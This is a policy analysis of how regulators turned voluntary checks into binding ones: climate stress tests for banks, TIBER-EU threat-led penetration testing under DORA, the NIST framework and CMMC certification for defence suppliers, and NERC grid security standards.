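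The Bank of England ran its exercise in 2021, giving the largest UK banks and insurers three 30-year scenarios. In one, governments tighten climate policy early and gradually. In another, they wait ten years and then act abruptly, which causes a short recession. In the third, they take no further action, and temperatures reach 3.3°C above pre-industrial levels.

The Bank of England's *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022) put the average cost to firms at 10–15% of annual profits. Climate risks added about £110 billion to the banks' losses in the late-action scenario, where climate-related credit losses were 30% higher than with early action. The firms had to assume their balance sheets would stay as they were at the end of 2020. That probably overstated the losses, because a bank has 30 years to stop lending to a failing industry. The Bank thought firms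 could bear the cost of the transition without a substantial effect on their capital.

The European Central Bank (ECB) followed in 2022 with a test of 104 banks. About 60% had no framework for climate stress testing. The results had no direct effect on capital requirements.

The Federal Reserve's 2023 pilot involved six of the largest US banks. For physical risk, each bank estimated how a severe hurricane, and separately a hazard it chose, would affect its property loans over one year. For transition risk, each bank compared current policies with a path to net zero emissions by 2050, over ten years. The Federal Reserve's *Pilot Climate Scenario Analysis Exercise* (2024) states that the exercise had no consequences for capital or supervision. The Fed only summarised what the banks submitted, whereas it produces its own estimates in its regular stress tests.

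All three exercises were pilots in that they tested a method without setting capital requirements. They were not clearly voluntary, because a bank cannot easily refuse its supervisor.

### What the banks could not measure

Banks in both the US and the UK lacked basic facts about their borrowers. The US banks reported gaps in their data on buildings' age, construction materials and number of floors, on insurance cover, and on borrowers' emissions. UK firms often did not know where their corporate customers' assets were, so they could not tell whether a factory, for example, was likely to flood. They also had no standardised data on emissions from those customers' supply chains.

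The methods varied as much as the data. To model the hurricane, some US banks had outside vendors simulate thousands of storms, while others designed a storm path to hit the places where they had lent most. Most of the six then fed the results into their existing credit models, which assume that past relationships between the economy and loan defaults will continue. The vendors' models were proprietary, so the banks struggled to check them. The Federal Reserve's *Governance and Risk Management* notes that the pilot allowed banks to use models they had not fully validated.

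The Bank of England compared different firms' loss estimates for the same corporate customers and found that the most conservative were on average about ten times the least conservative. On a £100 million loan, one bank might expect to lose £1 million and another £10 million. A capital requirement based on these estimates would reward the more optimistic bank.

### Written expectations in Europe, withdrawal in the United States

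The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, published expectations on climate risk in 2019. The Bank used the 2021 exercise to check firms' progress and press them to do more. *Preparing for a Climate Transition*, by the advisory firm ISS, describes it as a learning exercise that would not change capital requirements but sped up the adoption of the 2019 expectations. In December 2025 the authority replaced those expectations with more detailed ones.

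The EU took a similar course. The ECB published its expectations in 2020, two years before its climate stress test. The European Banking Authority's guidelines on managing environmental and social risks took effect for larger banks in January 2026.

These expectations come closer to a de facto requirement than the exercises did, and they can affect capital indirectly. According to ISS, the 2019 UK statement requires firms to hold capital against climate risks that are material to them. Each firm assesses those risks itself, so no common test sets the amount.

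In January 2025, the Fed left the Network for Greening the Financial System, the international group of central banks whose scenarios it had used in the pilot. That October, the federal bank regulators withdrew the climate risk principles they had issued for large banks in 2023, saying that their general risk management standards were enough. No US climate test requires banks to keep investing in data and models, though the six in the pilot had told the Fed that they planned to.

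### Crisis, measurement, politics and law

A crisis helped make the IMF programme binding, but a crisis alone was not enough, since the Asian crisis had produced only a voluntary scheme. The 2008 crisis began in the large economies, including one that had declined to take part, and their governments then agreed to regular assessments. Climate change has not yet caused a banking crisis that could have the same effect. The Bank of England also found that firms could absorb the transition costs, which gave supervisors less reason to hurry.

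Poor measurement probably helps to explain why none of the three central banks used its climate test to set capital. US banks sued over the models in the Fed's ordinary stress test, which rest on far better data, and a climate test used to set capital would have been much easier to challenge. The IMF could make its assessments compulsory without settling every dispute about method, because a country can disagree with the findings and does not have to act on them.

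Europe and the United States probably diverged because of differences in political backing. Measurement problems cannot explain the split, because banks on both sides of the Atlantic reported much the same ones. The UK government had adopted a net zero target, and the Bank of England's financial stability committee has a secondary objective of supporting the government's economic policy. The Fed had no comparable instruction. In its 2024 summary, it even reminded readers that it neither prohibits nor discourages lending to any type of customer.

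The Fed said it left the network because the group's work had moved beyond the Fed's statutory mandate. But Congress had not changed that mandate since the 2023 pilot, so the law alone cannot explain the withdrawal. Legal authority did matter in the IMF's case, where an existing treaty duty let the Board avoid a long negotiation.

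## Simulated cyberattacks on banks: from CBEST and TIBER-EU to EU law

The European Union has made a largely voluntary cybersecurity test compulsory while keeping most of the method. In this test, known as a threat-led penetration test, specialists follow an authority's rules to attack a bank's live systems as criminals or hostile states might. The Bank of England began its scheme, CBEST, in 2014, and the European Central Bank (ECB) published a common European version, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Since January 2025, EU law has required the largest banks and other important financial firms to take such a test at least every three years.

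By then, supervisors had used the method for years. They never gained as much experience with climate tests, where banks' loss estimates for the same customers differed tenfold. The result of a simulated attack is also easier to interpret, because it is simply whether the testers reached the payment system.

An ordinary penetration test checks for technical flaws, often in a single system. A threat-led test covers the whole firm, including its staff and procedures, and shows whether the bank's defenders notice an unannounced attack.

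### How a test works

A small control team inside the bank manages the test and keeps it secret, including from the bank's defenders, known as the blue team. An outside company researches the threats, testers known as the red team carry out the attack, and officials called test managers oversee the process for the authority. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the current procedure, which closely follows the voluntary one.

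Once the authority notifies the bank, the bank has six months to submit a document that lists all its critical or important functions, such as processing payments, and explains why the test will include or leave out each one. The document also describes the "flags", the objectives that the testers will try to reach. For a payments function, a flag might be access to the system that releases large transfers. Both the bank's management body and the authority must approve the document.

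Next, the threat intelligence company usually spends about four weeks studying who might attack this bank and what an outsider could find out about it. It proposes attack scenarios, and the head of the control team selects at least three. The company's report must cover an interruption of service, the corruption of data and a breach of confidentiality. One of the selected scenarios may be based on a threat that has not yet appeared.

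The testers turn the scenarios into a plan, which the control team and the authority must approve, and then carry out the attack over at least 12 weeks. They report to the control team and the test managers every week. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access they failed to gain themselves, so that the bank learns how it would cope with a more successful attacker. Live systems can crash or lose data during the test, so the head of the control team can suspend it if real harm threatens.

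When the attack is over, the control team tells the defenders that it was a test. The testers have four weeks to write their report, and the defenders have ten weeks to write theirs, which lists what they detected at each step. Within the same ten weeks, the two sides go through the attack again together. They also hold a joint exercise, called purple teaming, on the weaknesses that the testers found and, where relevant, on anything they could not test.

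Finally, the bank writes a summary of the findings and a remediation plan, both due eight weeks after the authority confirms that the two reports are complete. For each finding, the plan gives the root cause, the proposed fix and its expected completion, the staff responsible, and the risk of not fixing it. A bank that ran the shortest permitted attack but used all the time allowed for the other steps would need about 14 months, not counting the authority's reviews.

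### From national schemes to EU law

CBEST and a Dutch scheme were the models for TIBER-EU. In CBEST, the regulator leads the exercise, and the companies that carry it out need accreditation from CREST, an industry body, according to *Comparing the TIBER-EU Framework with Other Established Non-EU TLPT Frameworks*, a June 2026 review by Malta's financial regulator (MFSA). The Dutch central bank, which called its scheme TIBER (Threat Intelligence-based Ethical Red Teaming), published a guide for core payment institutions in 2017.

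As more countries planned their own schemes, a bank active in several countries risked having to take a separate test in each. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2018) was meant to prevent this. For example, German authorities could lead the test of a German bank, and their Dutch and Belgian counterparts could accept that test if it met the common requirements.

Countries could choose whether to adopt TIBER-EU, and authorities in those that did could either invite firms to take part or require them to. Italy's regulators promoted the tests on a voluntary basis from 2022, as CONSOB's *TIBER-IT National Guidance* describes. Since the invitations came from supervisors, some of these tests were probably mandatory in practice well before the law changed.

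The EU adopted the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) in December 2022. DORA required the EU's banking, insurance and securities authorities to draft the detailed testing rules "in accordance with the TIBER-EU framework" and in agreement with the ECB, which had published that voluntary framework and so had a say in the binding version. DORA applied from January 17, 2025, but the Commission's detailed rules entered into force only on July 8, so for almost six months firms had a duty to test without final rules on how to do it.

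TIBER-EU still exists as a non-binding handbook that explains how to carry out what DORA requires in a test. The ECB revised the handbook in early 2025 to match DORA, and firms may follow it as long as it is consistent with that law.

The EU made the tests compulsory without a cyber crisis comparable to the 2008 financial crisis, which had prompted the IMF's members to accept compulsory assessments. It seems to have been enough that the method already worked and that the EU wanted to avoid a patchwork of national schemes.

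### What changed when the tests became compulsory

The table compares the 2018 framework with the rules that now apply.

| | TIBER-EU in 2018 | EU law since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who takes part** | Firms that the authorities invite or oblige | The most important banks, payment firms, insurers and market operators, unless the authority exempts them |
| **How often** | No fixed cycle, but not "too frequently" | At least every three years, though the authority can change the frequency |
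| **Length of the attack** | No legal minimum | At least 12 weeks |
| **Joint replay** | Participants "should" replay the attack | Compulsory within ten weeks, along with purple teaming |
| **Testers** | Outside companies only, ideally with accreditation | Minimum experience and references; some firms may use their own staff |
| **Attestation** | The firm's board and its outside providers sign it | The authority issues it |
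| **Detailed technical findings** | Only the firm receives them | Test managers also receive the two teams' reports, but can ask for versions without sensitive details |
| **Summary and remediation plan** | The firm's supervisor or overseer receives them | The testing authority and the firm's supervisor receive them |

Most of these changes made firms' existing practices mandatory and defined them more precisely. The 12-week minimum, for example, came from experience with TIBER-EU tests.

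The law covers banks that regulators class as systemically important, globally or within a country. It also covers payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion of transactions in each of the previous two years, clearing houses, securities depositories, the leading trading venues and the largest insurers. Authorities can exempt a firm that meets these criteria if its risks do not justify a test, and they can add other kinds of firm, possibly including crypto companies.

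The rules on testers became more precise. An outside red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two more testers with at least two years each. Its company must supply five references from earlier work. The threat intelligence company needs three references and must always be independent of the firm being tested.

The law is looser than the voluntary scheme in one respect. TIBER-EU recognised only tests by outside companies, because in-house teams grow used to their own systems and colleagues. DORA lets some firms use their own staff, with the authority's approval, if they hire outsiders for every third test. The large banks that the ECB supervises directly must still use outsiders every time.

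The authority now also sees more detail. In 2018, only the tested firm received the technical findings about its weaknesses. Under the European Commission's rules, the test managers receive both teams' reports, although they can ask the firm to remove anything that would readily help an attacker. They have good reason to do so, because a file describing the weaknesses of every large bank in a country would itself be a target for attackers.

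### No pass or fail mark

TIBER-EU's designers chose not to grade the tests because they wanted banks to learn from them. The 2018 framework stated that a test would "not result in a pass or fail", and the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) repeats this. Grading would give banks a reason to choose easy tests, even though hard tests should reveal more of their weaknesses.

Under EU law, the attestation issued after a test still does not have to record how well the bank defended itself. It confirms that the test followed the rules, and it records the dates, the functions included, the length of the attack, any use of in-house testers and the papers that the authority examined. A bank whose testers reached all their targets can therefore receive the same attestation as a bank that stopped them early. The attestation's main purpose is to let authorities in other countries accept the test, and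 for that they need to know that the bank followed the procedure.

The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide*, published in November 2025 for the banks it supervises directly, explains what happens if a bank fails to carry out a valid test. The test manager first warns the bank so that it can correct the problem. If the bank does not, the ECB can end the test and order a new one, or in exceptional cases refuse the attestation. The bank may continue an unrecognised test for its own benefit, but it will not have met its legal duty. Under the voluntary scheme, authorities could also refuse to recognise a test, but the firm lost only the recognition.

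The guide also describes the purpose of a test slightly differently, as both a learning experience and "an effective supervisory tool". The TIBER-EU framework rules out a pass or fail, while the corresponding passage in the guide says the aim is "not simply" to indicate whether a bank meets the requirements, but also to show the bank its strengths and weaknesses. This small difference in wording fits the change in the test's legal status.

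### How far test managers are separate from supervisors

The second protection is to separate the officials who oversee a test from those who supervise the bank day to day. A bank may speak more openly to a test manager who does not also judge its risk management.

This separation has a weaker legal basis than the absence of a mark, because it appears only in a recital, an introductory paragraph that explains an EU regulation but creates no duties. The recital "strongly" encourages authorities to consider keeping test managers from supervising the same firm during the test, unless the authorities lack the staff or expertise. Under another recital, test managers and supervisors should cooperate closely on the summary and the remediation plan.

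In the ECB's own arrangements, test managers and supervisors have separate roles. A dedicated team organises the tests from the department that carries out on-site inspections, and it can assign a test to a similar team at a national authority. Each bank's regular supervisors belong to a different group, the joint supervisory team. That team has little part in the attack phase but is involved before and after it:

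- It gives its views on whether the bank should have to take a test, and on the scope.
- Once the test is over, it receives the results and assesses the remediation plan.
- It then uses the results in its supervision of the bank and follows up on them.

The separation therefore applies to how the test is run, not to its findings. The voluntary scheme did not offer complete separation either. In 2018, the ECB allowed authorities to include supervisors in the team that oversaw the tests and expected firms to agree their remediation plans in close consultation with supervisors. The bigger change is that a bank can no longer decline the next test if it dislikes how its supervisors used the last findings.

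The findings do not automatically affect a bank's capital requirement, which is the separation Barr wants for the Federal Reserve's stress test. But the joint supervisory team also carries out the yearly review used to set each bank's individual capital requirement, so a bank may reasonably fear that bad results will count against it.

### Where a bank could soften the test

A bank has more influence over this test than over a Federal Reserve stress test, because it proposes the scope, selects the scenarios and hires the testers. The authority has to approve the scope and the attack plan, and it can reject testers who do not meet the requirements. These checks should stop a bank from leaving out its most important system without a good explanation. They are less likely to catch a bank that fears the findings and picks the least aggressive of several qualified companies.

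The need for secrecy can also give a bank a reason to hide leaks. If the control team suspects that the defenders have found out about the test and could undermine it, it must tell the test manager immediately. The test manager may then decide that the bank no longer qualifies for an attestation. A bank whose control team reports a leak nine months into a test may therefore have to start again, when it might have received its attestation if the team had kept quiet. The weekly reports and the comparison of the two teams' accounts don't remove this incentive, but they make a leak harder to hide, since defenders who suddenly start looking in the right places will leave a trace in the logs.

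### Credit for earlier tests

According to the ECB's guide, a voluntary test after January 17, 2025 does not count as a DORA test and does not affect when the bank must take one. The guide has no specific rule for tests completed before that date. The ECB can change how often a particular bank is tested, which might let it take a recent voluntary test into account, but the guide does not commit it to doing so.

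The early participants did gain practice. The law copied the method they had already used, so they knew how to set up a control team and keep a test secret before they were legally required to.

The rules are more lenient for testers, who need references from earlier penetration tests and red team exercises, but not specifically from DORA tests. Requiring DORA references would have been unworkable at first, because the compulsory tests had only just begun and hardly anyone could have had experience of them. The MFSA concluded that work on voluntary TIBER tests since 2018 may count.

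The Maltese regulator also compared TIBER-EU with four schemes outside the EU. CBEST and Canada's I-CRT were the closest matches, mainly because a regulator oversees the process in both. Hong Kong's iCAST and Singapore's AASE matched only in part. Testers may cite experience from any of the four, but it does not qualify them automatically. The bank and the authority have to judge each testing company individually.

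### Cost and the shortage of testers

The ECB says three years between tests is the norm because of the resources and costs involved, so DORA's minimum of one test every three years matches what was already considered reasonable under the voluntary scheme.

A shortage of qualified testers may be harder to deal with. When the EU authorities consulted on the draft rules, most respondents considered the requirements for testers and threat intelligence companies too strict for a market with so few providers. Firms that have to hire testers have an interest in looser rules, but a Bank of Italy paper from May 2026, cited by the MFSA, also found a shortage of skilled professionals in the Italian market, with work concentrated among a few companies.

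The legal minimum does not require a large workforce. A country with 30 covered firms would need about ten tests a year. If three testers spent 12 weeks on each, the attacks would take 360 weeks of work, or roughly eight people full time. Real tests need larger teams and considerable preparation, but the calculation suggests that the shortage is of experience more than of people. A company cannot easily gain five references if banks hire only companies that already have them.

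The final rules allow a bank, in exceptional circumstances, to hire a testing company that does not meet all the requirements, if the bank takes steps to reduce the added risk and records them. This keeps tests on schedule, but frequent use of the exception would defeat much of the purpose of minimum qualifications. Firms in the same group or with a shared IT supplier can sometimes take one test together, which makes better use of the available testers.

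## The NIST Cybersecurity Framework and certification of defence suppliers

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department agency that also houses CAISI, wrote two sets of cybersecurity standards that differ greatly in how binding they have become. Its Cybersecurity Framework, published in 2014, is still voluntary for private firms, although some laws and contracts reward them for following it. Its Special Publication 800-171, on protecting sensitive government information, has been compulsory for defence suppliers since the end of 2017.

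At first the Pentagon let those suppliers vouch for their own compliance. After an audit found security failures, the Pentagon set up a certification scheme with outside assessors. From November 10, 2026, many suppliers that handle sensitive defence information would have needed an outside certificate to win contracts, but the Pentagon suspended that requirement in July, before it took effect.

### Functions, outcomes and tiers

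In 2012 the US Senate considered a bill on security standards for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Its sponsors dropped the compulsory standards to win votes, but the bill still failed. In February 2013 President Barack Obama ordered NIST to develop a voluntary framework. NIST developed the content with industry at public workshops and published the first version a year later. It released the current version, 2.0, in February 2024.

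The framework sorts cybersecurity work into six functions. Govern, which NIST added in 2024, covers policy and who is responsible for what. Identify covers working out which systems and data the firm has and what threatens them. The other four are Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover.

The functions are divided into categories, and the categories into 106 outcomes. Each outcome describes a result and leaves the method open. One under Protect reads: "Backups of data are created, protected, maintained, and tested." The firm decides how often to make the backups and where to keep them. For more detail, it can consult other standards that NIST has matched to the outcomes.

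To use the framework, a firm describes which outcomes it achieves now and which it wants to achieve, then plans how to close the gap. It can also rate its risk management on four tiers, from tier 1 (Partial), where it deals with problems case by case, to tier 4 (Adaptive), where it keeps adjusting its defences as threats change. A tier 1 rating is not a failure, and NIST advises firms to move up when the reduction in risk justifies the cost.

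A single pass mark would make little sense for the NIST framework, which was written for organisations of every size. A dental practice does not need the round-the-clock monitoring that a gas pipeline operator does. Staff of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, wrote in 2016 that there is really no such thing as complying with the framework. TIBER-EU also has no pass mark, but it omits one to encourage hard tests.

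This flexibility makes the framework hard to enforce. It imposes no obligations and is not very precise, so a legislature that wants to reward firms for following it or punish them for not doing so must first define what counts as compliance.

### Where the framework became partly binding

The clearest duty to use the framework falls on the federal government. In May 2017 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to use it to manage their cybersecurity risk. The order created no duty for private firms.

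Some regulators have built on the framework without making it compulsory. In 2015, federal bank regulators issued a self-assessment tool that they had mapped to the framework. When they retired the tool in August 2025, they pointed banks to version 2.0 of the framework, among other replacements. When the federal health care regulator sets penalties, a 2021 law requires it to consider whether a firm had followed recognised security practices, such as the NIST framework, for the previous 12 months. Power grids and pipelines have their own compulsory rules.

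Several states offer a safe harbour. Under Ohio's 2018 law, a company sued for failing to take reasonable care after a data breach can defeat the claim by showing that it had a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. Recognised frameworks include the NIST framework, SP 800-171 and several private standards. How much the programme must cover depends on such things as the company's size and resources and the sensitivity of its data. The defence works against negligence and other tort claims, but not breach of contract.

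Ohio's legislature stated that it was not setting a minimum standard, and a firm without a programme does not break this law. But a firm that wants the protection has to adapt within one year when NIST revises its framework. NIST can therefore tighten the conditions for protection without a new vote in Ohio. Utah, Connecticut, Iowa and Texas have passed related laws, though those in Connecticut and Texas shield firms only from punitive damages. A company cannot be sure in advance that it qualifies under Ohio's law, because it has to prove its defence in court, and the two sides may well disagree about what "reasonably" means.

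Large customers also ask suppliers how their security compares with the NIST framework, and insurers ask about many of the same safeguards, so the framework is in practice a requirement for some firms.

Nobody has a reliable count of the firms that use the framework. The consultancy Gartner estimated that 30% of US organisations used it in 2015 and projected 50% by 2020. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2022 that the responsible agencies had determined the extent of adoption in three of 16 critical infrastructure sectors. A firm can also adopt the framework in name and change very little.

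### Defence suppliers that grade themselves

The Pentagon wanted firmer assurance because its suppliers hold information such as technical drawings of weapon parts. According to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), the Pentagon relies on about 200,000 companies, roughly three-quarters of them small businesses. Firms that hold ordinary non-public contract information must meet 15 basic security requirements, while those that hold sensitive material known as controlled unclassified information must meet all 110 requirements in SP 800-171.

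These requirements are more precise than the framework's outcomes. One is to limit unsuccessful logon attempts, which an assessor can check by typing the wrong password a few times. Suppliers must meet the requirements under a clause in their contracts.

From November 2020 the Pentagon also required suppliers to post a score in a government database. A firm starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, depending on the requirement's importance. A firm without multifactor authentication, for example, loses five points. The lowest possible score is −203. A firm needed a score on file to win a contract, but the Pentagon set no minimum, and in most cases nobody checked the figure.

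### The gap between claimed and actual security

The Pentagon's inspector general had already found reasons to doubt suppliers' assurances. The secretary of defence requested the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) after contractors reported 248 cyber incidents in a little over three years. According to *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019), by the defence industry association NDIA, the auditors selected 26 contractors but could evaluate only nine. They found that contractors did not consistently meet the requirements, and that some failed to use multifactor authentication or enforce strong passwords.

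Nine firms are too few to show how common such failures were among thousands of suppliers. But Inside Defense reported that the inspector general found similar problems in a later audit of research contractors.

Government assessors also visit some suppliers and check their scores. A person quoted in GovCIO Media's *Where the Pentagon's CMMC Overhaul Could Go Next* described assessors telling a contractor that its real score was 100 to 150 points below the one it had reported. With a gap that size, a firm that claimed a perfect 110 would have a real score between 10 and −40. This is only one person's impression, but at least one lawsuit involved a larger gap.

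MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the firm its score was −142. MORSECORP left the old score in the database until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case.

The government brought the case under the False Claims Act, which lets it recover up to three times its losses from a firm that knowingly submits false claims for payment. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. The whistleblower in the MORSECORP case received $851,000.

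Two universities have settled similar cases. The government alleged that Georgia Tech and its research arm had reported a score of 98 for a campus-wide computer system that did not exist, and that a lab doing defence work had no antivirus software until December 2021. The research arm paid $875,000 in 2025. Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million in 2024 over allegations that it had not met the requirements under 15 contracts and had misstated when it would fix the shortfalls.

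Whistleblowers started all three cases. The cases show that a self-reported score can be badly wrong for years, but not how often this happens, because firms with accurate scores do not end up in court. The threat of a lawsuit probably makes some firms more careful, but it works only if somebody inside the firm knows the score is wrong and is willing to report it.

### Certification by outside assessors

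The Pentagon set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to verify that suppliers met their existing requirements. The first version had five levels and would have made nearly every supplier pay for an outside assessment. Small businesses objected to the complexity and cost, and in November 2021 the Pentagon reduced the levels to three.

| Level | Information the supplier handles | Security requirements | Who checks |
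|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Ordinary contract information | 15 | The supplier, every year |
| **2** | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The supplier or, for defence-related information, an outside assessor, every three years |
| **3** | The most critical controlled information | 110, plus 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

At Level 2, a supplier needs at least 88 of the 110 points for a conditional certificate. It can leave only certain requirements unmet, most of them minor, and then has 180 days to meet them. At every level, a senior company official must confirm each year that the company complies, so a false statement can still lead to a False Claims Act case.

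CMMC clauses began to appear in contracts on November 10, 2025, at the start of a three-year phase-in. During the first phase, most new contracts with the clause required only a self-assessment, though some already required outside certification. The second phase, due a year later, would have made outside certification the normal condition for contracts involving defence-related controlled information.

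The Pentagon depended on private companies to carry out the assessments, and by December 2025 only 92 were authorised. They drew on 633 certified assessors, of whom 290 were qualified to lead a team. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* estimates that roughly 100,000 or more contractors would eventually have needed an assessment. With each contractor assessed every three years, that means about 33,000 assessments a year, or more than two a week for each lead assessor. The workforce could have grown during the phase-in, but it would have had to do so very quickly.

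In March 2026 GAO warned that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials answered that they could waive the assessment for particular contracts. GAO replied that frequent waivers could undermine the programme, whose purpose was to verify compliance.

### What certification would cost

The US Small Business Administration (SBA) estimates that compliance can cost a small supplier about $593,800 with an outside assessment and $388,600 with a self-assessment, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). The SBA's head said the programme affected more than 100,000 small businesses. A machine shop that earns only part of its income from defence work might reasonably give that work up.

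The Pentagon's estimates were much lower. In 2021 it put the cost of an assessment at between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type, excluding the cost of the security measures themselves. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the rule that established the scheme, explained that suppliers already had a contractual duty to pay for those measures.

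That reply is partly persuasive. The SBA's two figures differ by $205,200, so outside assessment accounts for about a third of the higher one. Much of the rest is probably the cost of security that suppliers had been promising since 2017, so the firms facing the largest bills may be those that had done the least to keep that promise.

But an old legal duty can still be too expensive for a small firm, and the government adds to the expense when it labels information carelessly. Suppliers told the Pentagon in 2026 that its offices marked controlled information inconsistently (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, 2026). A company that receives a wrongly marked drawing may have to secure its systems to a higher standard than the drawing needs.

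### The Pentagon suspends the second phase

On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, accepted the cost objection it had earlier resisted. It announced in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) that it was suspending the second phase and all later steps because compliance costs were forcing innovative companies out of defence work. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also said there were too few assessors to meet the November deadline, according to the department's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026).

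Besides postponing the future requirement, the Pentagon told contracting officers to remove level 3 requirements and third-party level 2 assessments from contracts and tenders that already included them, according to Crowell & Moring's *Department of War Immediately Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026). It had spent years taking the programme through public rulemaking, but it suspended the second phase with two memoranda. This was possible because the requirement reached suppliers through individual contracts, and the Pentagon could change what it asked for as a customer.

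Suppliers must still protect the information, assess themselves and post their scores. The Pentagon says it will also carry out "select government-led assessments". A firm that lies about its score still risks a False Claims Act case, but an outsider is less likely to check the score than under the second phase.

The EU kept simulated cyberattacks compulsory for banks despite a similar shortage of testers, but its problem was much easier because its law covers far fewer firms, and they can better afford the tests.

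Davies said in September that a public consultation had drawn over 1,100 responses, more than half of which favoured the pause and some degree of reform. She criticised certification for checking a firm's security at a single point in time, and said CMMC ignored the machinery on manufacturers' production lines. Both criticisms are fair, though a self-assessment every three years has the same weaknesses.

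Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, disagreed in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), arguing that this was the wrong moment to loosen the standard. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, told the Pentagon that self-attestation had already been tried and had failed. It has an interest in compulsory assessments, but the audits and settlements support its point.

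Some suppliers are still pursuing certification despite the pause. In a survey by Redspin, a company that sells CMMC services, most respondents either had a level 2 certificate or were still working towards one, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Redspin's respondents are probably keener on certification than the average supplier. Certified suppliers can still show their certificates to customers, but their uncertified competitors no longer face the November deadline.

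Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that by late October the Pentagon's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term changes to the programme. In September, Davies had acknowledged that the Pentagon still needed a way to prove that suppliers were following the rules.

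## Security rules for the power grid and pipelines

US power companies and pipeline operators followed voluntary security guidance until a disaster prompted the government to impose binding rules. A blackout in August 2003 led to compulsory cybersecurity standards for the grid in 2008. A ransomware attack in May 2021 led to the first binding order for pipelines that same month. In both industries, companies for a time decided for themselves which of their facilities were critical, and many reported that they had none.

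### The blackout of 2003

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry body, wrote reliability standards for the high-voltage grid for decades, and power companies followed them voluntarily. Before the 2003 blackout, a bill in the U.S. Congress would have let NERC file its existing standards with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which could then have made them mandatory. The bill did not become law.

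On August 14, 2003, a power failure spread across eight states and Ontario and left up to 50 million people without electricity, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The August 14, 2003 Blackout One Year Later* (2004). The American and Canadian governments set up the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force to investigate. Its final report, *August 14th Blackout* (2004), concluded that the blackout could have been prevented and called "first and foremost" for mandatory reliability rules with substantial penalties. Congress provided for such rules in the Energy Policy Act of 2005.

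The blackout occurred because power lines touched overgrown trees and a utility's alarm software failed, not because of hackers. But the 2005 law defined reliable operation to include withstanding a cybersecurity incident, so the new powers also covered computer security.

NERC adopted a voluntary cybersecurity standard in 2003. In 2006 it replaced this with eight standards on topics such as background checks on staff, access to control rooms and recovery after an attack. FERC approved them in January 2008, which made them binding, with three years allowed for full compliance.

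### Industry drafts and a regulator approves

The 2005 law split the work between NERC and FERC. NERC drafts each standard with the industry's participation. FERC can approve the draft or send it back, and it can order NERC to fill a gap, but it cannot write a standard itself. In September 2025, for example, FERC gave NERC 18 months to submit new or modified standards on security risks from suppliers (FERC, 2025). Once FERC has approved a standard, NERC and its regional partners audit companies and can fine them, and FERC can also enforce the standard itself.

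This arrangement uses engineers who know the equipment, but it lets an industry draft its own exceptions. The 2008 standards allowed companies to apply "reasonable business judgment" and, for some requirements, to accept a risk instead of dealing with it. In *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008), FERC approved the standards but ordered NERC to remove both provisions.

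NIST, the agency that later wrote the voluntary Cybersecurity Framework, told FERC that the new standards would leave private power companies' systems less protected than comparable federal ones. It recommended that FERC adopt them, with FERC's improvements, only as a stopgap and move within two to three years to rules based on the standards for federal agencies. FERC acknowledged that NIST's standards might well be better but declined to require them, because adopting them immediately would delay any binding cybersecurity rules. This reason did not fully answer NIST's proposal, which included a transition to avoid such a delay.

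### Companies with nothing critical

Under the first of the eight standards, each company devised its own method of assessing risk and used it to list its critical assets, meaning facilities or equipment whose loss would affect the reliability of the grid. It then listed the computer systems essential to those assets. The other seven standards protected those systems, so a company that named no critical assets avoided most of the work.

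In April 2009, NERC's chief security officer, Michael Assante, wrote to the industry about a survey covering the second half of 2008. *Critical Cyber Asset Identification* (Assante, 2009) reported that only 29% of the companies that owned or operated power plants had named at least one critical asset, compared with just under 63% of transmission line owners.

The letter did not accuse anyone of cheating. Assante expected most small companies to have no assets of the highest priority, and he offered an engineering explanation for some of the other empty lists. Engineers design the grid to keep working if any single large component fails, so by that reasoning hardly any individual power plant is critical. But an attacker can disable many plants at once or misuse equipment that is still running. If ten 300-megawatt plants use the same vulnerable control software, for example, the grid can easily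 cope with losing one but perhaps not all ten.

Before FERC approved the standards, a company called U.S. Power warned it that New England had so much reserve capacity that any generator there could logically assume none of its plants was critical. FERC told NERC to provide more guidance and to arrange for outsiders to review companies' lists, but in 2011 it was still pressing NERC for a method of outside review.

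In a letter later that year, FERC (2009) noted that the survey had counted small and large companies equally, so it could not show how much of the country's generating capacity belonged to the 29% that named assets. If those companies were mostly large, they might have owned much of it. FERC still considered the gap in protection serious. The survey also could not show whether companies that listed no assets had made an honest misjudgement or wanted to avoid expense.

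Assante asked companies to treat every asset as critical until they could show that it was not. NERC's audits were due to begin that July. In December, NERC (2009) removed a reason to delay corrections by counting compliance deadlines from April 1, 2010, for any asset that a company added to its list before that date. Companies that corrected their lists early would therefore not face earlier deadlines.

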